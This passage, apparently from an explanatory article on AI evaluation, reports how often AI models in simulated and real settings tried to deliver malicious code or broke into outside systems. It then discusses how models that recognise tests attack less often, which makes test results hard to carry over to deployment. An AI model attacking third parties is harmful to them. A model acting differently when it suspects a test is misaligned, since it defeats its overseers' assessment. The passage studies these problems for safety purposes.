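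Counts from larger populations look very different. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate set of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems.

| Population | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the 100 simulated exercises | Tried to deliver malicious code | 60% |
| Mythos 5 in the original exercise | Any unsanctioned action affecting outsiders | 9 of 43, or 21% |
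| Claude in hacking tests thought to allow internet access | Broke into an outside system | 3 in 141,000, or 1 in 47,000 |
| Claude in a much wider set of tests and training runs | Broke into an outside system | 4 in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million |

The events differ, and the last two rows cover several models, so differences between the estimates don't show that any of them is wrong. The rate falls by a factor of more than 2,000 between those two rows, mainly because the wider set includes millions of transcripts in which no such break-in could have happened. Neither row gives a rate for ordinary customers, whose agents do different work with more safeguards. The counts also include only the incidents that were found, and Anthropic's first scan missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

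### When a model recognises the test

Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often in the 100 exercises. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test of whether they behave as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

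Suppose a model attacks in 1% of test runs, but writes that it suspects a test in 80% of them and never attacks in those. Its attack rate in the remaining runs is 5%. That may be a better estimate of its rate in deployment, where it will have fewer reasons to suspect a test. The estimate is still uncertain, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time.

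Believing that its surroundings are fake can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack a target that it thinks doesn't exist. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 often decided on poor evidence that its real target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many real programmers use such assistants. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

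A low attack rate can also result from a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its main stated reason for stopping was practical obstacles. It might attack more often where attacks are easier.

All these effects undermine extrapolation. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, test queries and deployment queries no longer come from the same distribution, and more testing won't correct the mismatch.

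Developers could improve the estimate by using logs of real use to measure how often dangerous states occur. Suppose they search 10 million logged tasks and find 200 in which a stuck agent began probing the systems of an unrelated third party. If replays from those points lead to an attack in 10% of runs, the estimated rate is 20 attacks per 10 million tasks. If the search finds only half of such tasks, the true rate is twice as high. The estimate also leaves out harm that arises in other ways, and it depends on replays being realistic enough that the agent doesn't recognise them as tests.
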